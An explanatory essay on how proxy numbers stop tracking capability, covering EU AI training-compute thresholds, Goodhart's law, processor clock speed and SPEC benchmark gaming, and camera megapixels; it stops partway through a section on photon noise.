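# When capability proxies stop tracking capability: clock speed, megapixels, engine size and AI compute thresholds

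## How a number comes to stand for performance, and how it can fail

People often judge a technology by one number that is easy to read, such as clock speed for processors, megapixels for cameras, or engine displacement (the volume that the pistons sweep) for cars. Since 2023, lawmakers have relied on a newer number of this kind, the amount of computation used to train an AI model. These numbers stand in for what people really want to know. A buyer wants a fast computer or a good picture, and a regulator wants to know which AI models could do serious harm. But legislators need a measure that a company can calculate and an official can check, so they base the rule on a number that has so far tracked what they care about. The practical question is what happens to the rule when the number stops tracking it.

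A *proxy metric* is an easily measured quantity that people use in place of something harder to measure. *Capability* means what a system can do when someone tests or uses it, rather than what went into building it. A *threshold* is a value of a metric above which a legal duty, tax or restriction applies.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, shows why a regulator might use a proxy. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its ability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) concede that listing those tasks is not feasible. Many firms have to decide whether the law covers them, so the Commission wanted a condition that is simple to check and chose *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Commission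 calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

Developers can also estimate compute before training begins. Tying rules to capabilities would be more direct, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, but developers often discover capabilities only after training, or even after release. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe a trade-off in which capability tests and risk estimates measure danger more directly but are much harder to carry out. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds more narrowly, arguing that they may be the only workable proxy until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well.

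### Three uses of one number

People can use a proxy to rank products of the same design, compare different designs, or mark a fixed level of capability in law. Each use relies on a different assumption.

Ranking products of the same design by a single number requires the fewest assumptions, because the other factors stay constant. Heim and Koessler argue that, for a given architecture and training method, a model's compute directly affects what it can do. Comparing products across designs requires the other differences to be small or to cancel out. For a legal threshold to work, the number must still indicate the same level of performance years after the legislature chose it.

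A proxy can easily meet one of these conditions and fail another. If every AI developer adopts a better method in the same year and needs half the compute for the same result, ranking still works, and so does comparison among that year's models, but the figure in the statute now corresponds to a higher capability than its drafters had in mind. A legal threshold can also work when the proxy is poor for comparison. If the models of concern used a hundred times more compute than everything else, a proxy that is wrong by a factor of three would still sort them correctly. Two versions of one design may also differ so little that chance decides which is better, even though the same number separates large systems from small ones well. Evidence that a proxy works or fails is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which use it concerns.

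### Four ways of failing

Improvement may start to come mainly from another factor, even though the old number still contributes something. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen in AI. Developers would keep one large model and repeatedly improve it with additional training that uses little compute, so capability would advance while total compute hardly changed. The researchers thought this would make compute-based rules completely ineffective, but saw no sign of it at the time.

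A physical limit may stop the number from rising while performance keeps improving, as happened with clock speed in the 2000s. Old and new products then have about the same number, so a threshold covers nearly all of them if it is set below the plateau and none if it is set above.

Manufacturers may raise the number at the expense of performance. If customers pay for megapixels, manufacturers can divide a sensor of the same size into more, smaller pixels even if the pictures don't improve. This does more damage than a plateau in the number, because the number keeps rising and buyers keep trusting it.

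Finally, makers may design products to sit just under a legal line. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) argues that general accounts of metric-gaming tend to miss this, because legal rules create lines as well as measuring conduct. It defines *boundary compliance* as the case where

0 ≤ θ − r ≤ ε

Here θ is the legal threshold at a given time, r is the riskiness of a firm's conduct on the same scale, and ε is a small margin. A firm in that band obeys the law. The sign of the practice is a cluster of firms in the band that would otherwise have spread out. Erben and colleagues expect something similar with AI, because every legal definition of compute rewards designs that satisfy its wording but not its purpose. They also note that research could suffer, since developers may drop promising methods merely because they use a lot of compute.

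The remedy depends on why the number failed. A better number may be enough if a new factor has come to matter more or physical limits have stopped the old number from rising, since neither requires anyone to react to the number. But makers who inflate a number or keep it below a threshold have the same reason to manipulate its replacement.

### Goodhart's law

That second kind of trouble is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an account reposted on a central-banking blog, he recalls how central banks in the early 1970s tried to control inflation through the money supply. Each country tended to target whichever measure of money had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney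 that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway line and based it on only limited observation. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

The slogan leaves out Goodhart's point that authorities who have set a target want to show success and so may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate.

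*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a metric can fail. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and accepts whatever scores above a cutoff on M.

- *Regressional*: picking high scores also picks out error, so the true quality of what one picks is lower than it looks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
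- *Extremal*: selection pushes the metric into a range where nobody had observed the relationship, and there it no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own action changes the relationship, as when a cluster of windmills alters the wind that justified building them.
- *Adversarial*: someone with different goals exploits the metric, as in the story of colonial officials who paid for dead cobras and got cobra breeders.

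How much harm a proxy causes depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the simple case M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the gap between them. If ξ follows a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has a very weak effect. If large gaps are common enough that ξ has a thicker tail than the goal, the relationship reverses among the highest scorers, so that a higher score goes with a worse result. A good average correlation therefore gives little assurance to a regulator who is interested only in extreme cases.

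Inflated numbers and products designed to avoid a threshold are both adversarial cases of Goodhart's law. A shift to another source of improvement resembles the extremal variant, because a relationship learned under old conditions stops holding. But Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse caused by optimization, and a proxy can become outdated without anyone optimizing it. A physical limit on the number hardly fits Goodhart's law at all.

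Makers of consumer products want the number to be high, but when a rule's duties begin above a certain amount of compute, AI developers have a reason to keep compute low and capability high. Heim and Koessler consider compute fairly resistant to this, because with fixed methods less compute means a weaker model, whereas a developer could probably lower its score on a particular test without giving up much. They class better methods as natural progress, not evasion. That is a fair judgement of motive, but the threshold still loses its meaning as methods improve.

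### The vocabulary of AI training

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, arranged in a fixed structure called the architecture. It handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pre-training*, the first, general stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, or *loss*. *Post-training* covers the later stages, which improve reasoning and behaviour with worked examples, human ratings or practice on problems. *Inference* is the use of the finished model to answer or act, which leaves the parameters unchanged.

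The balance between these stages has shifted. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of for a language model was 14%. Based on these figures, they advised regulators to count only pre-training. In 2025 Erben and colleagues reported that post-training had used about 20% of the compute for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and said they would not have predicted this a year earlier. Some models also use more compute at inference because they work through a problem at length before answering, and training compute does not include those operations.

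AI compute is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A thousand A100s at top speed would need roughly a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for the most advanced models. In practice they would need longer, because language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of a chip's peak speed.

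A short formula gives the training compute of most language models to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Training compute in FLOP, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations, as Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) did in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The software then works backward from the error to find how each parameter should change. This takes about twice as many operations, or 4N, because at every layer it has to compute both the correction to the parameters and the error signal for the previous layer. The total is about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens.

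The Commission's guidelines work through some real but unnamed models. One has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Another model has 0.6 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. It has less than a sixth of the first model's parameters but used about 1.7 times the compute, so parameter count and training compute rank the two models in opposite orders.

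The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues compare the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. In *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token, N should include only the active parameters.

One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Across 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts an error of 30%. Since thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart, such differences matter only for models close to a threshold.

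### Errors on either side of a line

A threshold can misclassify products in two ways. A *false positive* is a product above the threshold that lacks the property the rule is meant to catch, and a *false negative* is a product below the threshold that has it.

The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP of training compute as an indicative threshold, above which it expects a model that generates language to be general-purpose. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets both criteria, but if it does nothing else well, it is a false positive, and the Commission's guidelines do not treat it as general-purpose. They do treat a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks. For the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can contest its classification, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below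 the compute threshold for that category.

A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but burdens more harmless ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires a metric that more closely tracks the property it stands for, or a further check on models near the threshold.

How much error is tolerable depends on what the threshold triggers. If a developer only has to register a model, a false positive means some unnecessary paperwork, which *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* considers negligible compared with the harms at issue. A false positive would be more serious if the threshold triggered a ban on release. Heim and Koessler conclude that, in general, crude proxies should trigger light, provisional duties, and capability tests should determine when more burdensome ones apply.

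People must first agree on what counts as an error. Erben and colleagues ask whether a compute threshold should find the most advanced models of the moment or every model that reaches a particular level of capability. A model that needed little compute and matches the best systems of three years ago belongs below a threshold meant to find the current frontier. But it is a false negative if the threshold is meant to find models with a fixed dangerous ability that those older systems already had.

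## Clock speed and processor performance

A processor works in cycles timed by a clock signal. Clock speed is the number of cycles per second, so a 3 GHz processor goes through three billion cycles every second. How fast a program runs also depends on how much work the processor does in each cycle, but in the 1990s many buyers treated clock speed as the speed of the computer.

### The execution-time equation

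The time a processor takes to run a program is

T = I × CPI × t

Here I is the number of instructions the processor carries out, CPI is the average number of cycles per instruction, and t is the length of one cycle. Since t is one divided by the clock speed f, the equation can also be written T = I × CPI / f. Engineers call this equation the iron law of processor performance.

Suppose two chips run the same program of 10 billion instructions. A 3 GHz chip that needs 1.5 cycles per instruction on average takes

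(10^10 × 1.5) / (3 × 10^9) = 5 seconds

A 2 GHz chip that needs only 0.8 cycles per instruction takes

(10^10 × 0.8) / (2 × 10^9) = 4 seconds

A 2 GHz chip can outperform a 3 GHz chip by using fewer clock cycles per instruction on average. That average can fall below one cycle because modern processors work on several instructions at once.

Manufacturers usually sell one design at several clock speeds. Within such a family, I and CPI hardly change, so running time falls almost in proportion as clock speed rises. On Intel's own performance index, iCOMP, a 500 MHz Pentium III scored 1650 and a 1000 MHz version scored 3280, almost exactly double. Performance within a family also depends on the size of the *cache*, a small, fast memory on or near the processor that saves it from waiting for the much slower main memory. Three closely related Intel chips of the late 1990s, all running at 300 MHz,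 scored 226, 296 and 332 on an earlier version of the index, mainly because their caches differed.

CPI can vary a great deal between designs. On the first version of iCOMP, a 60 MHz Pentium scored 510, while a 100 MHz chip from the older 486 family scored 435. In July 2001 Steve Jobs of Apple showed an 867 MHz PowerPC G4 finishing a task in 45 seconds, while a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 took 82 seconds. The Pentium 4 used about 3.6 times as many cycles on that task, but Apple had picked the task, so the result is poor evidence about the two chips in general. Jobs used the phrase "the megahertz myth" for the belief that more megahertz meant a faster computer.

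### Long pipelines and the Pentium 4

The Pentium 4 needed so many cycles because Intel had designed it for a high clock speed. A processor fetches each instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result. In a *pipeline*, separate parts of the chip, called stages, handle these steps, so the chip can decode one instruction while it fetches the next, as on an assembly line. Each stage has to finish within one cycle, so the slowest stage limits the clock speed. Designers can raise the clock speed by dividing the work into more, shorter stages, but each instruction still needs the same work.

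Shorter stages have drawbacks. Programs frequently reach branches, where the next instruction depends on a result the processor has not yet computed. The processor guesses which instructions come next and starts on them. If the guess is wrong, it has to discard that work and refill the pipeline, which takes more cycles when the pipeline is longer. *The Microarchitecture of the Pentium 4 Processor* (2001), by Hinton, Sager and colleagues at Intel, reports that the part of the pipeline refilled after a wrong guess grew from 10 stages in the Pentium III to 20 in the Pentium 4.

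Boggs, Baktha and colleagues (2004), in *The Microarchitecture of the Intel® Pentium® 4 Processor on 90nm Technology*, counted about one wrong guess per 100 instructions when an earlier Pentium 4 ran a file-compression program. If each wrong guess wastes 20 cycles, together they add about 0.2 to CPI, compared with 0.1 in a pipeline half as long. Waiting for main memory also takes more cycles at a higher clock speed, because the memory is no faster. The circuits between pipeline stages also need a fixed amount of time, which takes up a larger share of a shorter cycle.

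Intel knew about these drawbacks but expected a net gain in performance. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a 50% increase in frequency that raises performance by only 30%. The chip in their example does about 13% less work per cycle (1.3 / 1.5 ≈ 0.87). A buyer who went by clock speed would have expected a 50% gain. Microprocessor Report's *Pentium 4 (Partially) Previewed* (2000) had warned before the launch that deep pipelines typically complete fewer instructions per cycle, especially in office software, where branches are common.

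The Pentium 4 went on sale in November 2000 at 1.5 GHz, one and a half times the clock speed of the Pentium III at the time. Clock speed overstated this gain in performance, but it had understated some earlier gains, when designers had increased the work a chip did per cycle. According to Hinton and colleagues, Intel's 286, 386, 486 and first Pentium chips would have run at about the same clock speed if made with the same manufacturing technology. Yet the Pentium did almost twice as much work per cycle as the 486.

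Customers' habits influenced the design. In The Register's *Happy 40th birthday, Intel 4004!* (2011), Intel's Steve Pawlowski said the long pipeline may have been a marketing decision, "but that's what people bought at the time". The extra megahertz did make many programs run faster, so Intel was not simply inflating a number. Still, it had a commercial reason to prefer a design with a high clock speed over an equally fast one with a low clock speed, which is the kind of pressure Goodhart's law describes.

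### Dennard scaling and the heat limit

For decades manufacturers could raise clock speeds without melting the chip because smaller transistors use less power. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rules in 1974, and engineers call the result *Dennard scaling*. Derek Jones, who writes the blog Shape of Code, goes through the reasoning in *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). The power that a transistor uses in switching is roughly

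P ≈ C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the operating voltage and f is the frequency. Suppose a manufacturer shrinks every dimension by a factor α and lowers the voltage by the same factor. Capacitance falls by α, and the smaller transistor can switch α times as often. Its power becomes

(C/α) × (V/α)² × (αf) = CV²f / α²

Each transistor now uses 1/α² as much power and takes up 1/α² as much area, so α² times as many fit on the same piece of silicon and the heat per square millimetre stays the same. A typical step had α ≈ 1.4, which in theory gave twice as many transistors and a 40% faster clock with no extra heat.

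The rules depend on lowering the voltage at every step, which manufacturers could no longer do by the early 2000s. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Lowering the operating voltage without lowering the threshold makes the transistor slower, so designers had lowered both. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and this leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (2005), trace the limit to the thermal voltage, which depends on temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. According to Jones, the insulating layer beneath the gate also leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick.

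If the voltage stays fixed while everything else shrinks, the sum comes out differently:

(C/α) × V² × (αf) = CV²f

Each transistor uses as much power as before, but the same area holds α² times as many of them, so power per unit of area rises by a factor of α². Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) reached the same result in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, projecting that power per unit of area would rise fourfold in two generations if engineers simply kept shrinking existing circuits and running them faster.

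The end of Dennard scaling is hard to date exactly. Horowitz and colleagues saw voltages level off from the 130-nanometre generation of manufacturing, Dennard and his co-authors placed the turning point at the next generation, 90 nanometres, and Jones dates the halt to 2007. Manufacturers had never followed the scaling rules exactly. They kept chips at 5 volts until the mid-1990s because other components ran at that voltage, then lowered it more slowly than the transistors shrank. They also raised clock speeds faster than the rules assumed, roughly doubling them with each generation, partly by lengthening pipelines. Heat per unit of area had already grown about thirtyfold by 2005, so chips could tolerate little more heat when voltages stopped falling.

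The first Pentium 4 used 55 watts at 1.5 GHz. Pawlowski told The Register that Intel's "wake-up call" came when server buyers refused to go above 130 watts per processor.

In August 2001, when Intel had just introduced a 2 GHz Pentium 4, its executive vice president Paul Otellini said he expected the design to reach 10 GHz during its lifetime (Grevstad, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*, 2001). His forecast was in line with the earlier trend. *The Free Lunch Is Over* (Sutter, 2004) extended the trend from before 2003 and found that it would have led to a 10 GHz chip by early 2005. Intel lengthened the pipeline again for the 2004 version of the chip, to 31 stages according to bit-tech's *Marketing blunders of our time*. In October 2004 the company cancelled its planned 4 GHz model and stopped at 3.8 GHz (The Register, *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium*, 2004). The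 fastest Pentium 4 therefore ran at 38% of the speed Otellini had expected. In 2018 some of Intel's desktop processors had a base clock of 4.2 GHz, still less than half of 10 GHz.

Intel and its competitors used the additional transistors to put several processors, or *cores*, on one chip, which made performance even harder to express as a frequency. Sutter explained that two 3 GHz cores do not amount to a 6 GHz processor, because the cores spend time coordinating with each other and a program written as a single sequence of steps can use only one of them. Most programs at the time were written this way.

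### Separating faster transistors from better design

*CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, 2012) used a Stanford University database to measure what drove the gains. The database holds specifications and test results for 790 processors from 17 manufacturers, covering forty years. The paper estimated how an old design would perform if built with newer transistors, and attributed the remaining improvement to better design or better software.

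They measured transistor speed with a small standard circuit, an inverter that drives four identical inverters. Its delay, called FO4, is the time a signal takes to pass through. If a chip ran at frequency f₁ with a delay of FO4₁, its estimated frequency on newer technology is

f₂ = f₁ × (FO4₁ / FO4₂)

If the delay halves, the estimated clock speed doubles. To estimate performance, the researchers assumed that it rises with clock speed as long as the chip also gets a bigger cache. Main memory does not speed up with the processor, so without more cache a faster chip would spend more time waiting for data. They quadrupled the cache for every doubling of clock speed, using the rule of thumb that this halves the number of times the processor has to go to main memory.

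The researchers measured performance with benchmarks from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium whose members include competing manufacturers. A SPEC benchmark times a computer on a fixed set of programs. Older chips had run older versions of the benchmarks, so the researchers converted those scores by comparing results from machines that had run two versions.

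The researchers found that faster transistors and better design had contributed almost equally to performance since the Intel 386 of 1985. Design and software together accounted for a hundredfold improvement. The equal split is only an estimate, since it depends on the assumption about caches and on a chain of converted scores, and the method ignores wiring delays. The researchers checked their adjusted figures against Pollack's rule, an older rule of thumb that performance grows with the square root of a design's complexity, which means an exponent of 0.5. They found an exponent of 0.46 when they measured complexity by core area and 0.37 when they used transistor count.

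Danowitz and colleagues estimate that processors in 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz if clock speed had risen only as fast as transistor speed. Most of the rest of the increase came from doing less work in each cycle. The 386 had a two-stage pipeline, while the last main version of the Pentium 4 had more than thirty stages. Designers also built faster adders and other circuits, which shortened the cycle without reducing the work done in it. A buyer therefore could not tell whether a higher clock speed came from faster transistors, better circuits or less work per cycle.

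The same analysis explains why clock speeds stopped rising while processors kept improving. Transistors continued to get faster after 2000, but designers returned to shorter pipelines that did more work in each stage, because very short cycles wasted energy. The two changes roughly cancelled out in their effect on clock speed, but both improved performance.

### Performance after the clock stalled

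In *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, Preshing (2012) measured how much performance still improved after that. He used 5,052 SPEC results from 715 processor models to compare the speed of a single core on integer programs, which work with whole numbers. Mainstream performance rose 28-fold between 1996 and 2004, or about 52% a year. It rose 4.6-fold in the eight years from January 2004, or 21% a year. He drew the trend line by eye, but the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) also found that performance grew more than 50% a year until about 2004 and more slowly afterwards.

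Other estimates for the later period were lower. Preshing mentions an estimate of about 5% a year by Bill Dally of the chip company Nvidia, and a graph by Chuck Moore of AMD, Intel's main rival, in which single-core performance had begun to fall. Single-core performance is hard to measure partly because some compilers, the programs that translate source code into a processor's instructions, automatically spread a test meant for one core over several. Preshing tried to remove this effect by leaving out the six test programs that gained most from it.

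Several of the processors along his trend line had lower clock speeds than the Pentium 4 but performed better. The last column shows each score divided by the clock speed.

| Available | Processor | Clock speed | Score | Score per GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2004 | Intel Pentium 4 | 3.2 GHz | 8.1 | 2.5 |
| June 2005 | AMD Athlon 64 FX-57 | 2.8 GHz | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| July 2006 | Intel Core 2 Duo E6300 | 1.87 GHz | 11.4 | 6.1 |
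| September 2008 | Intel Core 2 Duo T9600 | 2.8 GHz | 17.9 | 6.4 |
| June 2011 | Intel Pentium G850 | 2.9 GHz | 31.7 | 10.9 |

The 2 GHz chip in the worked example has a real counterpart in the Core 2 Duo of 2006, which outperformed the Pentium 4 by 40% with little more than half its clock speed. By 2011 an inexpensive processor had almost four times the Pentium 4's performance at a slightly lower clock speed. A 2004 law covering processors above 4 GHz would have missed this improvement entirely.

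A more recent analysis puts a number on how little the clock now matters. In *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025), Jones used 9,161 results from SPEC's 2017 integer benchmark and fitted the formula

score = F × B^0.72 × f^0.2

where F is a constant for each processor family, B is memory bandwidth (how much data the memory can deliver per second) and f is the clock speed. If scores rose in proportion to clock speed, its exponent would be 1. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the clock speed raises the score by only 15%. The clock speeds in his data ran from 1.7 to 4.7 GHz, and that whole range accounts for a difference of about 22%, whereas the range of memory bandwidth accounts for a factor of two.

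Jones is a single analyst writing on a blog, and about 99% of his results come from Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC lines, which are mostly server chips. His formula leaves out cache size, which he suspects is behind most of the recent gains. Faster memory also tends to come with newer processors, so the formula may attribute to B gains from other improvements made at the same time. A family such as Xeon Gold also spans several generations of design. The low exponent is therefore compatible with the older finding that a faster clock helps when the rest of the chip stays the same.

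It has also become less clear which clock speed to use, because chips now change speed as they run, depending on workload and temperature. SPEC's record of a 2023 test on a server with Intel's Xeon Platinum 8490H, for example, lists a nominal frequency of 1.9 GHz and a maximum of 3.5 GHz.

### Indexes, ratings and model numbers

Chip makers were looking for a substitute for clock speed as a measure of performance long before clock speeds stalled. Intel introduced iCOMP in 1992, after its research showed that many buyers judged a computer by megahertz regardless of the type of processor. The index combined several benchmarks with fixed weights. A test of 16-bit integer work, typical of business software at the time, counted for 52%, and a test of 32-bit integer work counted for 15%. As software changed, Intel revised the index in 1996 and again in 1999, each time with a new baseline. A 120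 MHz Pentium scored 1000 on the first version and 100 on the second, so buyers could not directly compare scores from different versions.

Intel's competitors had a stronger motive to play down clock speed, because some of their chips did more work per cycle and clock speed understated their performance. From 1995, AMD and a smaller company, Cyrix, sold processors with a "performance rating", the clock speed of the Intel Pentium that they claimed to match. AMD dropped the system in 1997 after it confused customers, but revived the idea in 2001 for the Athlon XP. The Athlon XP 1800+ ran at 1.53 GHz. Officially, the number compared it with AMD's own earlier Athlons, but most people took it to mean a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4, as InternetNews noted in *AMD Bows Its Own XP with Athlon*. AMD also tried to keep the real frequency hidden by approving motherboards only if their start-up software displayed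 the model number and not the clock speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Performance Matters*.

AMD based the ratings on 14 benchmark applications and games. AnandTech thought the first ratings were conservative, since an older 1.4 GHz Athlon already competed well with a 2 GHz Pentium 4. Later reviewers were less satisfied. Tom's Hardware's *High-Flying* complained that the set included unpopular and outdated games and that AMD had replaced a file in one of the benchmarks. The ratings reflected performance better than clock speed did, but AMD chose the benchmarks used to rate its own chips.

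In 2004, Intel stopped using clock speed as its main selling point. Hachman (2004) reported in *Intel To Play Down Clock Speeds in New Naming Plan* that the company would sort its processors into 300, 500 and 700 series, much as BMW numbers its cars. A 3.6 GHz Pentium 4 became the Pentium 4 560, and a 1.8 GHz laptop chip became the Pentium M 745. The numbers reflected a mixture of clock speed, cache size and other features rather than measured performance, and buyers could use them only to compare chips within a series, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel: Processors are not just about Gigahertz*. The analyst Nathan Brookwood suggested that Intel made the change because it wanted to sell its efficient laptop chips to consumers and would have had trouble explaining their lower clock speeds. Unlike clock speed, the new numbers were not a physical quantity, so customers could not check whether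 a chip's number was justified.

### How manufacturers gamed SPEC

SPEC's benchmarks, published since 1989, gave engineers and server buyers a measure much closer than clock speed to what customers care about. The tests use substantial programs, SPEC sets rules for running them, and the results are in a public database. But the National Research Council cautioned that vendors often tune their computers for the benchmarks before publishing results, and that a score helps a customer only if the test programs resemble the customer's own work.

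Tuning is possible because SPEC distributes the programs as source code, and testers compile it themselves. This lets the benchmark run on very different machines, but every score then reflects the compiler as well as the processor. One program in the 2006 suite, Libquantum, spent most of its time in a single loop. Compiler writers learned to speed up that loop, and Danowitz and colleagues found that Libquantum scores rose 18-fold on one Intel design with no change to the hardware. The overall integer score is the geometric mean of the scores on twelve programs, so an 18-fold gain on one raises it by about 27% (18^(1/12) ≈ 1.27) if the other eleven run no faster.

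SPEC's rules allow compiler optimisations that would also help a wide range of other software. In early 2024 SPEC concluded that an Intel compiler had broken this rule with an optimisation for one program in the 2017 suite, a document converter. In its notice on the 2023 Xeon result, SPEC ruled that the optimisation used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" and had only narrow applicability. SPEC stopped publishing results obtained this way but kept the existing ones in its database for historical reference. TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* counted about 2,600 results with such a notice.

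This was a clear adversarial case of Goodhart's law, of a kind that also occurs with AI benchmarks, but its effect on the overall score was limited. The 2017 integer suite has ten programs, so even a 50% gain on one would raise the total by only about 4%. However, SPEC had published the Xeon result in February 2023, and customers could have bought servers because of it before the notice appeared.

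SPEC has responded by policing the results and replacing the programs every few years. SPEC (2026) released its current suite, SPEC CPU 2026, on 5 May 2026. It came nine years after the previous suite and has 52 tests, up from 43, according to heise's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years*. The suite also adds a separate reporting category for results from open-source compilers, whose code outsiders can inspect for optimisations that improve only benchmark scores.

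## Megapixels and picture quality

Clock speeds stalled because faster chips overheated, but no such barrier has stopped megapixel counts from rising. *Impact of Camera Pixel Count and Monitor Resolution Perceptual Image Quality* (Saad, Pinson and colleagues, 2015) reports that the camera that took the first digital picture in 1975 had a sensor of 100 × 100 pixels, or 0.01 megapixels. In September 2026, *OPPO is putting three 200MP cameras on its next flagship phone* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported on a phone with 600 megapixels in all. Manufacturers kept raising the number after it had stopped making much difference to ordinary pictures.

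A camera's sensor is a grid of tiny light detectors called pixels, and its megapixel count is the number of pixels in millions. The count measures how finely the sensor divides the picture. It does not measure lens quality, sensor size, how much light each pixel collects, or the quality of the software that turns the readings into a photograph.

### Why early increases were visible

The amount of detail in a picture depends on how many pixels fit along a line, whereas the megapixel count covers an area. For a sensor of a given shape,

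linear detail ∝ √(megapixels)

A 12-megapixel sensor with the common 4:3 proportions has 4000 × 3000 pixels. It would need 8000 × 6000 pixels, or 48 megapixels, to record details half as wide. Going from 12 to 24 megapixels improves linear detail by 41%, and going from 36 to 42 improves it by 8%. In the early years a manufacturer could double linear detail by going from 1 megapixel to 4, but a manufacturer starting from 50 megapixels has to reach 200.

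Early pictures also had fewer pixels than a viewer could see. The traditional standard of 20/20 vision corresponds to 60 pixels per degree of the visual field. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) moved a display towards and away from 18 observers until the observers could no longer detect a fine pattern, and found a higher average limit of 94 pixels per degree. At a viewing distance of 30 centimetres, one degree covers about 5.2 millimetres, so a 4 × 6 inch print needs about 1,160 × 1,750 pixels, or 2 megapixels, to reach the older limit and about 5 megapixels to reach the new one.

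Rudy Winston, a Canon spokesman, also said 2 megapixels was enough for prints of that size, according to a trade-show report by Reviewed from about 2007. On such a print, a buyer could see the improvement from 1 megapixel to 3, but could see the improvement from 8 to 12 only by enlarging or cropping the picture. Screens also limit visible detail, since a 4K display has only 8.3 million pixels.

### Diffraction and photon noise

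Light spreads slightly when it passes through an opening, which physicists call diffraction. Even a perfect lens therefore turns a point of light into a small blurred disc, whose diameter is

d = 2.44 × λ × N

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and N is the f-number, the focal length of the lens divided by the width of its opening. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.55 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). For a phone lens at f/1.8,

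d = 2.44 × 0.55 × 1.8 ≈ 2.4 µm

Samsung (2023) introduced the ISOCELL HP2, a 200-megapixel phone sensor with pixels 0.6 µm wide. On this sensor, the disc is four pixels across and covers about a dozen pixels.

Some detail finer than the disc survives because most of the light falls near the disc's centre. Contrast fades gradually as a pattern gets finer, and reaches zero when a light line and a dark line together are λ × N wide, about 1 µm at f/1.8. The finest pattern that 0.6 µm pixels can record has lines one pixel wide, or 1.2 µm per pair. A perfect lens would keep about 9% of that pattern's contrast, and real lenses keep less.

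A larger sensor has room for larger pixels. For *Studies on the effect of MegaPixel sensor resolution on displayed image quality*, Triantaphillidou, Smejkal and colleagues photographed test scenes with a 100-megapixel professional camera whose pixels are 4.6 µm wide. At f/3.5, the widest opening of most of its lenses, the blur disc is 4.7 µm across, about one pixel. The phone sensor has twice as many pixels on roughly a thirtieth of the area, so a buyer who went by megapixels would rank it first.

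Small pixels also collect less light. Photons, the particles of light, arrive at random, so a pixel that collects n photons on average will vary by about √n from one exposure to the next. The signal-to-noise ratio is

n / √n = √n

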